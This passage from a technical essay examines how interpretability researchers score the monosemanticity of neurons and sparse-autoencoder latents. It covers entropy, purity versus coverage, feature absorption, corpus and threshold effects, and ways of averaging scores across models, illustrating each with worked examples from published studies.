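Kopf and colleagues emphasise the best of the five descriptions, which beats the single description on both sets of neurons. But five attempts have a better chance of a good result than one. In a control experiment, they gave GPT-2 XL neurons descriptions that belonged to other neurons. The average AUC was 0.52, close to chance, but the best of five still had 0.65, as good as the single descriptions by GPT-4. So the best-of-five score of 0.85 with the neurons' own descriptions is a real improvement, but the fair comparison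 is with 0.65 rather than 0.5.

The average is also the more relevant figure for polysemanticity. If a neuron responds to five concepts, texts about any of them should activate it, and all five descriptions should score well. An average of 0.65 on GPT-2 XL suggests that many descriptions don't name real triggers. On Llama, the average of 0.52 gives little reason to believe that the five descriptions represent five meanings.

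The results for Gemma Scope, a public set of autoencoders for Google's Gemma models, show why the two scores should be read together. Its latents had the most similar descriptions at every depth, so they appear the most monosemantic, but their descriptions were the worst at predicting activations. Five descriptions can closely resemble one another even if they are all vague or mistaken. However, the low AUC may be partly an artefact, because the printed formula gives no credit for ties and a sparse latent is often zero on both texts. If the calculation followed that formula, chance performance would be below 0.5 for latents, and the paper's conclusion that neurons are easier to interpret than latents would be doubtful.

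PRISM always makes five groups, so it measures how varied a dimension's descriptions are rather than counting its concepts. A latent for animals might get separate descriptions for dogs, fish and birds. PRISM can still miss rare triggers, because it selects excerpts by their average activation. One mention of Socrates with an activation of 10 in an otherwise inactive excerpt gives an average of only 0.02.

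Human judgment has so far provided little support either way. Kopf and colleagues had one member of their team describe the groups for six dimensions without seeing the model's descriptions and rate how polysemantic each dimension seemed. They report a high correlation between these ratings and PRISM's score, but six ratings from one team member are weak evidence.

A later system lets the number of concepts vary. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronScope*, have a language model write one deliberately broad description of a neuron, split it into single conditions, and group the conditions that mean nearly the same thing. They count each group as one concept. Neurons averaged between 4.5 and 5.5 concepts in the tested layers of Llama-3.1-8B, and between 2.2 and 2.5 in those of Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B.

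The system then rewrites each group's description, using earlier scores as feedback. Scores rose by about 0.05 to 0.10 in every layer, for example from 0.453 to 0.508 in layer 5 of Llama, and mostly levelled off after five rounds. Rewriting can't change the number of groups, so the higher scores don't confirm that the number is right. An explainer prompted to keep every plausible cue will tend to produce too many conditions. If it writes longer descriptions for one model's neurons than for another's, those neurons will seem to have more concepts.

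### Limits on length

Another response to the objection is to keep descriptions too short to fit a list of unrelated triggers. DAME allows one sentence of at most 15 words, with a hard limit of 40 tokens. This works for a dimension with dozens of meanings, because the explainer has to leave most of them out, which should lower the score.

A word limit on explanations doesn't rule out dimensions with a handful of meanings, since a list of five triggers can be only eight words long. It can also penalise a dimension with one complicated meaning. "The closing bracket of a function call that is itself an argument of another function call" is over the limit, although a programmer might regard it as one concept.

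Varying the limit and seeing how the score changes would be more informative. In the example of latent 212, allowing the explainer to name a second trigger raised the score from 0.84 to 0.96. A gain like this on a real dimension would be a reason to suspect a second concept. However, a broad single concept, such as "text that tells somebody what to do", might predict contracts and recipes equally well, so the comparison would need to include one.

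## What one score leaves undecided about a dimension

Two dimensions that respond to quite different inputs can have the same semantic-consistency score. One dimension can also have different scores, depending on which texts, labels and values a researcher counts. Researchers can partly remedy most of these problems, usually by reporting something else alongside the score.

### Different mixtures, same score

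Suppose half of the texts that activate a dimension are contracts and the other half are recipes. Half of the texts that activate a second dimension are also contracts, but the rest are of fifty other kinds, at 1% each. Both dimensions score 0.5.

*Semantic entropy* separates them because it takes every class into account. If p_c is the share of the activating set that belongs to class c, then

entropy = −Σ p_c ln p_c

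The entropy is zero if all the texts belong to one class, and ln C if they are spread evenly over C classes. For the mixture of contracts and recipes, it is ln 2, or 0.69 nats (the unit of entropy when the logarithm is natural). For the dimension with fifty-one classes, contracts contribute 0.35 and the other fifty classes contribute 2.30, for a total of 2.65 nats. Raising e to the power of the entropy gives the number of equally common classes with the same entropy, which is 2 for the first dimension and about 14 for the second.

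The dimension with lower entropy isn't necessarily closer to having one meaning. The one with fifty-one classes may be a contract detector with a scattering of weak, accidental activations that a higher threshold would remove, while the other may respond to recipes as strongly as to contracts. Counting texts can't show this, so Cui and colleagues calculate entropy in three ways. They take p_c from the number of activating inputs in each class, from the total activation in each class, or from the average activation in each class. Suppose a dimension activates on 60 contracts with an average value of 8, and on 40 recipes with an average value of 2:

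| Basis for p_c | Contracts | Recipes | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of texts | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| Total activation | 0.86 | 0.14 | 0.41 |
| Average activation | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

Consistency and entropy can rank two representations in opposite orders. On ImageNet-100, Cui and colleagues' gated network with 1,024 dimensions averaged 22.31% consistency, against 17.58% for an ungated network with 4,096, which suggests its dimensions were more monosemantic. Its entropy, based on the number of images, was also higher (3.24 against 2.89), which suggests they were less so. On average, the most common class made up a larger share of a gated dimension's activations, but the remaining activations seem to have been spread more widely across classes.

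Entropy also has weaknesses. A dimension that activates on only four inputs can't exceed ln 4, or 1.39, even if each input belongs to a different class. Entropy also treats all classes as equally different, so a dimension whose inputs are half poodles and half terriers scores 0.69, the same as one whose inputs are half poodles and half contracts. It is probably most informative to report a simple list of the largest few classes with their shares.

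### Purity and coverage

Suppose 95 of the 100 texts that activate a latent are contracts. Its *purity* (or precision) is 95%. But if the corpus contains 2,000 contracts, the latent misses 1,905 of them, so its *coverage* (or recall) is under 5%. The usual way to combine the two is the F1 score, which is twice their product divided by their sum, or 0.09 in this case.

Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, found a unit with almost exactly these proportions. They studied AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, using 721,536 photographs that it had classified correctly. Of the 60 photographs that most strongly activated this unit, 59 showed Monarch butterflies. But the collection had 1,241 Monarch photographs, so about 95% of them fell outside the top 60, and 72 didn't activate the unit at all.

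Gale and colleagues applied several published measures of selectivity to the same unit:

| Measure | What it is based on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | share of the 60 strongest images that show Monarchs | 0.98 |
| Mean-activity selectivity | average value on Monarchs and on everything else | 0.92 |
| Maximum informedness | shares of Monarchs and of other images above the best threshold | 0.82 |
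| Recall | share of all Monarchs that are in the top 60 | 0.05 |
| False alarms | share of images above the informedness threshold that show something else | about 0.99 |

Mean-activity selectivity is the difference between the average activity on Monarchs and on other images, divided by the sum of the two averages. A score of 0.92 means that the average is 24 times as high on Monarchs. Informedness is the share of Monarchs above a threshold minus the share of other images above it. It would be 0.82 if, for example, 94% of Monarchs and 12% of other images passed. Even with that score, about 86,000 other images would pass along with about 1,170 Monarchs, because the other images outnumber the Monarchs by about 580 to 1.

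Earlier researchers called a unit an object detector if its precision was above 0.75, and this one passes easily. Gale and colleagues reject the label. They think the unit responds to an unknown feature that is more common in Monarchs than in other classes, which seems right. But the false-alarm figure exaggerates the problem because it depends on how rare Monarchs are. If half the images showed Monarchs, the threshold in the example would give a purity of 89%.

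The measures disagreed across the whole network. Of 2,239 units that Gale and colleagues tested in one layer, 1,487 had a mean-activity selectivity above 0.9, but only 14 had a precision above 0.9. No unit they tested had more than 8% of a class's images activate it more strongly than every image from the other classes. They also showed people images generated to activate each unit strongly. In another layer, only 3% of units had images in which at least 80% of viewers saw a recognisable object. For those units, the object viewers named matched the class with the highest average activation only 19% of the time.

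AlexNet is very different from current language models, so these percentages are weak evidence about them. But the same arithmetic applies to any dimension, which is a reason to report coverage whenever labels make it possible.

### Feature absorption

Feature absorption, where a more specific latent activates in place of a general one in some cases, systematically lowers coverage. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) documented this in *A is for Absorption* with a first-letter task, whose correct answers anyone can check. They gave the language model Gemma-2-2B prompts such as "dog has the first letter:" and used the public Gemma Scope autoencoders to study its activations on the word.

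In one of these autoencoders, latent 6510 looks like a detector for words that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. But it doesn't activate on "short", which the model can spell. Latent 1085 activates instead, and it appears to respond only to variants of "short". Its direction overlaps slightly with the direction for "starts with S" (a cosine of 0.12, about a fifth of latent 6510's). However, its value on "short" is about five times as large as latent 6510's values on other words, so it contributes about as much first-letter information on "short" as latent 6510 does on those words.

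Chanin and colleagues confirmed that the model uses this contribution. Setting latent 1085 to zero affected the model's preference for the right letter far more than setting any other latent to zero. After they removed the "starts with S" component from the latent's direction, setting the latent to zero no longer had a significant effect.

Latent 1085 would have a high consistency score for "short" because its activating set is entirely coherent. The score would not show that the latent also carries information about a first letter. Similarly, a score for latent 6510 would not show that latent's exceptions.

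Absorption happens because it reduces the sparsity penalty. In a toy model by Chanin and colleagues, a general concept appears in 25% of inputs and a specific one in 5%, always together with the general one. If each concept has its own latent with a value of 1, the reconstruction is perfect and the average penalty is 2 × 0.05 + 0.20 = 0.30. If the specific latent's direction contains both concepts, the general latent can stay at zero when both are present, which keeps the reconstruction perfect and lowers the penalty to 0.05 + 0.20 = 0.25.

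This calculation lets the combined direction be longer than the others. If all directions must have length 1, the specific latent needs a value of 1.41, but the penalty is still only 0.27. Autoencoders that Chanin and colleagues trained on such data learned the arrangement with the lower penalty, but they didn't when the concepts were independent. When the strength of the general concept varied, absorption was often partial. In one case the general latent had a value of 1.00 when its concept appeared alone and 0.22 when the specific concept was also present, so a threshold of 0.5 would hide the weaker activation.

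To measure absorption in a language model, Chanin and colleagues

1. train a linear classifier, or *probe*, to recognise a first letter from the model's activations;
2. find the latents that best detect the letter, adding another only if it raises the F1 score by more than 0.03;
3. collect the words that the probe classifies correctly but on which none of those latents activates;
4. estimate which latent has the largest effect on the model's spelling of each word;
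5. count the word as absorbed if that latent's direction has a cosine above 0.025 with the probe and its effect exceeds the next largest by at least 1.0.

The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number of words with that letter that the probe gets right. The second step allows for harmless splitting. For example, one autoencoder had separate latents for lowercase "l" and capital "L", which together covered the letter.

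Suppose the probe recognises 1,000 words that start with S, the main latents miss 150 of them, and 40 of those meet the conditions in the last step. The absorption rate is 4%, although the latents miss 15% of the words, because the rate counts only the misses attributed to absorption.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope and some they trained on small Qwen and Llama models. It was more common in wider and sparser autoencoders. Sparser ones also tended to have first-letter latents with high purity and low coverage, while those with many active latents per token tended to have latents with low purity and high coverage. A comparison based only on purity would therefore favour the sparser autoencoders and miss their low coverage.

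"A is for Absorption" describes its absorption rate as an underestimate, because the rate excludes cases where several latents share the absorbed concept or the main latent stays weakly active. The metric also doesn't work beyond layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then attention has already copied the first-letter information to a later token.

The test is still in use, for example in *Tree SAE* (2026). *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends it from letters to families of concepts. It also adds a fractional measure for partial absorption, which is how much other latents contribute when the main ones supply too little of the concept's direction.

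Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, use the word "absorption" for a different outcome, in which a general concept and its specific cases collapse into one shared direction. Suppose k specific concepts, such as apple, banana and pear, are present at once. An autoencoder can represent them with k latents or with one latent for fruit that loses the details. If λ is the penalty for each active latent and α is the size of each lost detail, the single latent is cheaper when λ + α²k < λk, or

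λ > α²k / (k − 1)

With α = 0.5, the penalty must exceed 0.5 for two fruits but only about 0.31 for five. On synthetic data, the formula predicted the change to within 15% in all 30 settings tested. In this case the general latent keeps its coverage and the specific latents disappear, so checking for low coverage of a general concept would not detect it.

### Coverage without labels

Most concepts are harder to label than first letters. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) estimates coverage without labels. It collects 15 passages that activate a latent, has a language model write similar ones, and calculates the latent's sensitivity, which is the share of the new passages that also activate it. Some latents whose activating passages were easy to interpret had only moderate or low sensitivity.

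A low result could mean that the latent misses cases of its concept, or that the new passages lack whatever activates it. For example, a latent might respond only to contracts about rented property, while the language model writing the passages might well produce other kinds of contracts. The study used human evaluation to check that the new passages shared the relevant property, which makes the second explanation less likely. A high result doesn't rule out absorption, because a latent for words starting with S could miss "short" and a few others and still activate on most of the new passages.

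### Strong and weak activations

The score of latent 212, the invented example, fell as the threshold came down. Even the lower scores hide part of the change, because each one includes the strong activations. Scoring separate bands of values shows more:

| Value | Excerpts | Legal | Recipes | Other | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 7 | 45 | 45 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1 to 7 | 155 | 75 | 60 | 20 | 0.48 |
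| 0 to 1 | 300 | 50 | 70 | 180 | 0.23 |

In the lowest band, recipes are the most common kind (assuming no single kind within "other" has more than 70 excerpts). A single score can't show that the most common kind has changed.

### One neuron, several corpora

The score depends on the corpus as well as the threshold. If a latent activates on 30% of contracts and 30% of recipes, then in a corpus of 990 contracts and 10 recipes its activating set has about 297 contracts and 3 recipes, for a score of 0.99. In a corpus with 500 of each, the score is 0.5. Reporting the share of each class that activates the latent avoids this problem, because that share is 30% for both classes in either corpus. But it still doesn't show whether the latent activates on concepts missing from the corpus.

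Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* that relying on a single corpus can be badly misleading. They ran BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, on 624,712 sentences from four sources: questions from the website Quora, two sets of text from Wikipedia, and online novels. For each sentence, they took the 768 numbers in the final layer at a special token that stands for the whole sentence, and treated each position as a neuron.

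The Quora sentences that most activated neuron 221 were questions about the meaning of songs. In one of the Wikipedia sets, the top sentences began with dates and described events such as the Battle of Britain. In the novels, they described people handling objects, such as a man taking a walkie-talkie out of his coat. A researcher with only one of these corpora could have confidently given the neuron a misleading label.

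To find out how common this was, annotators looked for patterns in groups of ten sentences. Some groups were the top ten for a neuron, some were the top ten for a random direction in the same space, and some were random sentences. The annotators knew which corpus a group came from, but not whether its sentences were random. These are the groups in which two annotators both found a pattern:

| Source of the ten sentences | Number examined | Both found a pattern |
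|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 25 | 80% |
| Random directions | 33 | 82% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% |

Bolukbasi and colleagues counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four corpora. Some of that variety may occur within a single corpus, because one group of sentences can show several patterns.

"An Interpretability Illusion for BERT" suggests three causes for a dimension appearing to have different meanings in different corpora. First, each corpus occupies its own region of BERT's activation space, and a simple classifier could tell the four corpora apart with high accuracy. Second, similar sentences lie close together, so the most extreme sentences in almost any direction are likely to resemble one another. Third, people see patterns that aren't there. One annotator found 23 patterns in 40 groups of sentences, and another found 40 patterns in 25 groups.

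Another possible cause is the difference between strong and weak activations. For a given neuron and pair of corpora, the activation ranges of the top ten sentences from each corpus overlapped only 38% of the time. In the other cases, all ten sentences from one corpus activated the neuron less strongly than any of the ten from the other. Ranking the sentences from all four corpora together would have shown which patterns appeared at the neuron's highest activations.

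The experiment found similar results for neurons and random directions, but its "neurons" were the final layer's coordinates, which aren't neurons in the strict sense. There was little reason to expect these coordinates to differ from random directions, so the experiment reveals more about the method of reading top examples than about MLP neurons or autoencoder latents.

The same study also found evidence of stable meanings. For each neuron and each of 915 common words, Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted sentences into five groups by activation and checked whether the word became steadily more or less frequent from one group to the next. It did for 23–30% of neuron-word pairs within a single corpus, compared with 1.7% expected by chance, but for only 1.9% of pairs in all four corpora. The same pattern would almost never appear in all four by chance, so those pairs probably reflect something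 general. But most patterns found in one corpus didn't hold in all four. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing any interpretation on several datasets, and the same advice applies to a consistency score.

### Concepts that cut across the labels

Grass, like blue sky, is a single concept that appears in photographs with many different object labels. If the photographs that activate a grass dimension are spread evenly over twenty kinds of animal, the dimension scores 0.05 when the labels are animals, with an entropy of ln 20, or 3.0. It scores 1.00 when the labels are backgrounds.

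Cui and colleagues found real examples among the dimensions with the highest entropy in an ungated non-negative network. The images that most activated these dimensions shared backgrounds such as grass and water. Cui and colleagues call these textures non-semantic, which makes sense if the aim is to classify the main object, but grass is as good a concept as a bird for someone who wants to know what a dimension stands for. They showed only the images with the strongest activations, so these dimensions may be less coherent at lower values.

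Cui and colleagues' gates raise the score by suppressing such dimensions. But a linear classifier trained on the gated features identified the background of bird photographs 93.38% of the time, compared with 93.33% without gates, so the higher score doesn't mean the network had stopped representing backgrounds.

One remedy is to score each dimension against several sets of labels, such as topic, grammar and language, but with enough labels, one will fit by accident. Suppose a latent activates on ten texts and a researcher tries 1,000 unrelated yes-or-no labels, each true of half the corpus. The chance that at least one label is true of all ten texts is about 62%. To guard against this, the researcher can choose the best label using half of the activating texts and calculate its score on the other half.

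### Positive and negative values

The dimension h = x₁ − x₂ is positive for legal texts and negative for recipes. If any non-zero value counts as an activation, the dimension scores 0.5 on equal numbers of each. If a researcher scores the two signs separately, each sign scores 1.00.

Cui and colleagues use the first approach, counting a dimension as active if its absolute value exceeds 0.00001. Taking the absolute value makes no difference for non-negative features. Separating the signs would not have raised the scores of their ordinary contrastive features much, because a dimension that is positive on half of a balanced 100-class dataset can't score above 2% on its positive values.

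The question matters more for autoencoders designed to use both signs, such as the BiJumpReLU design of Hu and colleagues and the one proposed in *AbsTopK* (2025). For these latents, it is natural to score each sign separately.

Two perfect scores still don't show how many concepts the dimension represents. A dimension that is positive on formal writing and negative on informal writing would also score 1.00 on each side, but most people would describe it as a single scale of formality. Law and recipes aren't opposite ends of a scale, yet the scores are the same in both cases, so somebody has to judge whether the classes are related.

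### What high and low scores support

If 95 of the 100 texts that activate a latent are contracts, a new text from the same source that activates it is probably a contract too. Given the sample size, the true share is likely between 89% and 98%. The score also rules out an even mixture of contracts and any other labelled class, at that threshold and in that corpus. It doesn't show whether a new contract will activate the latent or what the latent contributes to the model's output.

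A low score supports a weaker conclusion than a high one. If the largest class makes up 20% of the activating set, knowing that the dimension is active isn't enough to predict any listed class. But the dimension may still represent a single concept missing from the list, or detect a listed one at a higher threshold. Calling it "polysemantic" is reasonable if it responds strongly to at least two classes, with the same sign and in more than one corpus, and nobody can find a single concept that covers them and predicts its response to new texts.

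## Averaging scores to compare whole models

To claim that one model is more monosemantic than another, a researcher has to combine each model's thousands of scores into one number. Researchers usually take the plain average, which counts every dimension equally, even though some dimensions are active far more often and more strongly than others.

Suppose every dimension of model A scores 0.5, while half of model B's dimensions score 0.9 and the other half 0.1. Both models average 0.5. But if B's poor dimensions carry 80% of its total activation, its average weighted by activation is

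0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26

and A's is still 0.5. If B's good dimensions carried the 80% instead, its weighted average would be 0.74. A researcher who counted dimensions scoring above 0.8 would find none in A and half of them in B.

The plain average is the expected score of a dimension picked at random. The weighted average is the expected score when dimensions are picked in proportion to their total activation, so it is more useful for explaining what a model does on ordinary text. For someone looking for a few clean detectors, the number of dimensions scoring above 0.8 matters most.

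With m dimensions, scores sᵢ and weights wᵢ that add up to 1, the two averages differ by

weighted − plain = Σ (wᵢ − 1/m) sᵢ

This is zero if the scores are uncorrelated with the weights, however uneven the weights are. Uneven activation therefore distorts a plain average only if the most active dimensions score differently from the rest.

### Choices that move an average

A dimension that never activates has no semantic-consistency score, so a researcher has to leave it out of the average or give it a value. Filus and Pokuciński give such latents a Tversky score of 0. If 400 of 1,000 latents never activate and the rest average 0.70, the overall average is 0.70 if the inactive latents are left out and 0.42 if they count as zeros. A latent that activates on a single text has a perfect consistency score, so running more text through the model could raise a latent's score from 0 to 1, then lower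 it as the latent activates on more texts.

Whether a latent counts as dead also depends on the cut-off. Zhang and Wang found that almost all latents activated at least once across about 122,000 tokens. When they counted latents active on fewer than one token in 1,000 as dead, the typical share of dead latents ranged from almost none to about 80%, depending on the autoencoder's design.

The number of dimensions can raise or lower an average score. The widest image autoencoders that Pach and colleagues trained had more good latents than the narrowest but a lower typical score. Greater width can also raise an average over concepts, because that average uses the best latent for each concept and a wider autoencoder has more candidates. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this by subtracting the score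 of an untrained autoencoder of the same size. In its tests on image models, wider autoencoders matched human annotations better, but the matched latents responded less reliably when a single attribute of an image changed.

Sparsity can matter even at a fixed width. *CE-Bench* (2025) compared 36 autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B with the same number of latents and found that its interpretability score tended to be lower at higher sparsity levels. Zhang and Wang found no consistent relation between sparsity and their own score. Across 88 combinations of model, design and width, only 3.4% of the correlations with sparsity were significant, fewer than the 5% expected by chance. But most combinations had only three or six sparsity settings, so this test could easily have missed a moderate effect.

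The same activation threshold in raw units can be stricter in one model than in another. If a latent's values all double and its direction becomes half as long, the reconstruction stays the same, but more of the latent's weak activations exceed a threshold of 1. A threshold at a fixed percentile of each dimension's own values avoids this, but it excludes the weaker activations of dimensions that are often active.

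The choice of concepts can reverse a ranking. Suppose a typical latent in one model activates equally on ten breeds of dog, while a typical latent in another has 60% of its activations on poodles and 40% on Siamese cats. With species as labels, the first model scores 1.0 and the second 0.6. With breeds as labels, the first scores 0.1 and the second still scores 0.6. The corpus also affects which dimensions enter the average, since a latent for Python code, for example, never activates on a collection of contracts.

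### Averages from models that have learned nothing

Average explanation scores can rise with model size even without training. Heap and colleagues compared Pythia models with randomised copies. They sampled 100 latents from each autoencoder and tested whether a language model could use a latent's description to recognise which tokens activate that latent. Scores rose with model size for both the trained and the randomised models. The randomised copies scored lower than the trained models at 70 million parameters, but the gap was smaller at 6.9 billion.

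A likely reason is that the autoencoders had 64 latents for every entry in the model's activation vector. Larger models therefore got wider autoencoders, whose latents may be more specific and easier to recognise. Whatever the reason, a higher average in the larger model would not by itself show that training had given it clearer dimensions.

Latents from randomised models, however, tended to activate on only one or a few tokens, while latents from trained models responded to a wider variety of tokens in later layers. In a further control, Heap and colleagues gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred. Scores fell to near chance, which suggests that the randomised models had scored well because they preserved the identity of each token.

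Randomising the autoencoder instead of the model leads to a similar problem. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) fixed either the latents' directions or their activation patterns at random values. These baselines scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders. A difference of 0.03 between two models would be hard to interpret, because an autoencoder can get most of its score with so little learning.

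### Dominance

Zhang and Wang designed their evaluation, DAME, to find out whether the most active latents score differently from the rest. They define a latent's *dominance* on a token as its share of all latent activation there:

ρᵢ(x) = |zᵢ(x)| / Σⱼ |zⱼ(x)|

If three latents are active on a token with values of 6, 3 and 1, their dominances are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A latent's mean dominance is the average of its dominance over all tokens, including those where it is inactive. A latent with a dominance of 0.6 on 1% of tokens and zero elsewhere has a mean dominance of 0.006.

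Activation was very uneven. In the median autoencoder, 3.3% of the latents accounted for half of all activation, and 26.6% accounted for nine tenths. Although the autoencoders had thousands of latents, the ten that activated most often typically accounted for 7.8% of the activation on a token. In extreme cases, a single latent accounted for up to 60%.

Dominance is an imperfect measure of importance. It doesn't account for the lengths of the latents' directions, so it matches their contributions to the reconstruction only if those lengths are equal. It also doesn't measure the latents' effect on the model's output. Zhang and Wang describe dominant latents as those that contribute most to the model's computation, which is a stronger claim than the definition supports.

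### Results from more than 600 autoencoders

Their benchmark covered over 600 autoencoders of seven designs, mostly for small models such as GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. For the monosemanticity test, they divided each autoencoder's eligible latents into four equal groups by mean dominance and sampled 20 from each. They then measured how often a judge with a short description of a latent could put three passages in the right order of activation. The study reports a total of more than 28,000 sampled latents. (At 80 per autoencoder, that would cover only about 350 of them, so some autoencoders probably had too few eligible latents or weren't part of this test.)

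The judge got the order right 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter and 64.1% for the rest. The dominant quarter had the lower average in 65.2% of autoencoders. The gap varied between designs:

| Design | Accuracy, most dominant quarter | Gap from the other three quarters, in points | Median active latents, as a share of the layer's entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 61.5% | −5.9 | 5% |
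| TopK | 59.2% | −5.1 | 7% |
| Matryoshka | 61.6% | −4.0 | 5% |
| P-anneal | 67.1% | −3.2 | 21% |
| Standard ReLU | 60.5% | −1.1 | 33% |
| JumpReLU | 58.7% | +1.1 | 53% |
| Gated | 60.8% | +1.7 | 127% |

Zhang and Wang suggest that the deficit is absent from the JumpReLU and Gated designs because those autoencoders weren't sparse enough. The typical Gated autoencoder had more latents active on each token than the layer has entries, which spreads dominance thinly. The table fits this explanation, but their comparison of autoencoders grouped by number of active latents doesn't. They found a significant deficit in 50–68% of the autoencoders in each group, including the group with 1,000 to 5,000 active latents. If density removed the deficit, the deficit should have been much rarer in that group.

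The gap also changed sign between sets of autoencoders for the same model. The dominant quarter did better than the rest by 2.7 points in the autoencoders that Zhang and Wang trained on GPT-2 small, but worse by 1.4 points in an existing set for that model.

### How much the gap matters

The average gap of 2.3 points is small, at 0.28 standard deviations, though it is very unlikely to be due to chance across the whole benchmark (p = 6.8 × 10⁻⁸). It is also too small to detect reliably in a single autoencoder. With 20 questions per latent, for 20 dominant latents and 60 others, sampling error alone gives the gap a standard error of at least 2.8 points.

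Weighting by activation would barely change the typical average. The average is 63.5% when all four quarters count equally, and it would be about 62.0% if the dominant quarter accounted for 90% of the activation, assuming that scores and activation are unrelated within each group. In this respect, the real autoencoders are much closer to model A than to model B.

Weighting can still change which autoencoder looks better. Among the Pythia-160M autoencoders from a public benchmark, BatchTopK averaged 64.7% over all four quarters and Gated averaged 63.3%. In the dominant quarter alone, Gated was higher, at 62.4% compared with 57.3% for BatchTopK.

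Zhang and Wang tested whether the deficit depended on how they measured it:

| Check | Gap, in points |
|---|---|
| Comparing dominant latents with others that activate about as often | −2.1 |
| Asking for descriptions of up to 15, 30 or 60 words (28 autoencoders) | −4.5, −4.1 and −4.8 |
| Trying two explainers with two judges (6 autoencoders) | −3.3 to −18.8 |

The deficit appeared in every check, so it doesn't seem to result just from dominant latents activating more often or needing longer descriptions. But the last row shows how much its size depends on the language models used. All six autoencoders in that check had a deficit under the original explainer and judge, so the check can't show how common deficits are.

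The evidence from larger models is weaker. The dominant quarter scored lower in 41.7% of the autoencoders for Qwen3-8B, 50.0% for Qwen3-14B and 41.7% for Qwen3-32B, about the rate expected if dominance made no difference. The Qwen3 autoencoders were BatchTopK, the design with the largest deficit in the main benchmark. For Gemma-2-9B, with a different set of autoencoders, the figure was 75.0%.

### A test without a language-model judge

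A latent could also do badly on the ranking test because its strength is hard to describe. To avoid this problem, Zhang and Wang trained autoencoders on artificial activations built from 128 known concepts. For each latent, they used 25,000 examples to choose the concept that best matched its activating set, then calculated this score on another 25,000:

score = (r − p) / (1 − p)

Here r is the share of the latent's activating examples that contain the chosen concept, and p is the share of all examples that contain it. The ratio r is the same kind of quantity as the semantic-consistency score, and the formula rescales it so that a latent at chance level scores 0 and a perfect latent scores 1. If a concept appears in 20% of all examples and 60% of activating examples, the score is 0.5.

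Across 210 autoencoders, the dominant quarter usually scored lower than the rest (p = 1.6 × 10⁻¹²). Its average was 0.08 to 0.09, depending on the number of latents, compared with 0.10 to 0.11 for the others. Both groups scored so near chance that neither was close to monosemantic.

A second measure was the difference between each latent's correlations with its best and second-best concepts. This difference was significantly smaller for dominant latents in 71 of 105 autoencoders, including all 15 JumpReLU ones but only 3 of 15 Gated ones. This supports the idea that poor sparsity settings hid the deficit in the real JumpReLU autoencoders, but gives little support for the same explanation of the Gated ones.

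Dominant latents did better on another measure, correlation with the single best-matching concept, averaging 0.447 compared with 0.273 for the rest. Correlation rises with coverage as well as purity, so dominant latents may detect more of a concept's occurrences while also activating more often without it. Their correlation with the best "either of two concepts" target was higher still, at 0.616, as one would expect if they mix two concepts.

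The synthetic results make it more plausible that dominant latents are less pure, at least in small artificial cases, but they don't show that this causes the deficit in language models. On two autoencoders with deficits of 11.8 and 9.5 points, Zhang and Wang also scored the same latents with a yes-or-no test of whether each was active, and the deficit disappeared. They take this as a weakness of yes-or-no tests. It could equally mean that descriptions of dominant latents are as good as other descriptions at predicting when a latent activates, but worse at predicting how strongly. For one dominant latent, described as detecting XML tags and their attributes, none of the rankings were correct, although XML markup is not an obvious mixture of concepts.

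### Properties of a unit and of a set of units

Even a perfect average, weighted or not, can belong to a useless representation. If an autoencoder had 1,000 latents and all of them detected the word "Monday", every latent would be monosemantic. Zhang and Wang argue that monosemanticity is a property of individual units and cannot by itself determine whether a set of them is good for explaining a model. They propose five requirements for such a set:

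| Requirement | What it applies to | Usual proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Each unit stands for one concept | a single unit | explanation scores |
| No two units stand for the same concept | a pair of units | similarity of the latents' directions |
| Every concept has a unit | the whole set | accuracy of the reconstruction |
| No unit goes unused | the whole set | share of latents that rarely activate |
| Few units are active at once | the whole set, on one input | number of active latents |

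The first four follow from the ideal of a one-to-one match between concepts and units, and the fifth follows from the needs of human readers. Zhang and Wang consider all five necessary, but not sufficient to show how the model uses the units.

The best practical argument for measuring more than monosemanticity is that increasing it can reduce completeness. Across 246 autoencoders, the rank correlation between an explanation score and how well the reconstruction preserved the model's predictions was −0.66, and among those with about 4,000 latents it was −0.88. The autoencoder with the highest average explanation score would therefore often leave out more of what the model represents.

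Duplication is harder to measure. Zhang and Wang call two latents redundant if their directions have a cosine of at least 0.7. In the median autoencoder, latents in the dominant quarter had 1.64 times as many redundant partners as the average active latent. But one pair above the cut-off was a latent for "they" and a latent for "he" and "she", and the two never activated on the same token. They write similar directions, but someone studying grammatical number would want to keep them separate.

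The five requirements also don't suit every purpose. Someone who needs a single reliable detector for legal text can ignore completeness, and duplicates would do little harm. Requiring all five makes the most sense when the aim is to account for everything a layer represents.

### Conditions for a fair comparison

A comparison of two models should use the same texts and either the same labels or the same explainer and judge. If the models tokenize text differently, the researcher can score whole passages so that both models have the same inputs. The dimensions should also come from comparable layers and be of the same kind, not MLP neurons in one model and residual-stream coordinates in the other.

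When comparing autoencoders, it is better to match the number of active latents and the reconstruction quality than to match only the training settings. Zhang and Wang borrowed settings from earlier work for models of different sizes, and the typical number of active latents ranged from about 50 to more than 1,000 across designs. If no pair of autoencoders matches on both, the researcher can train several at different sparsity levels and compare the scores across the whole range.

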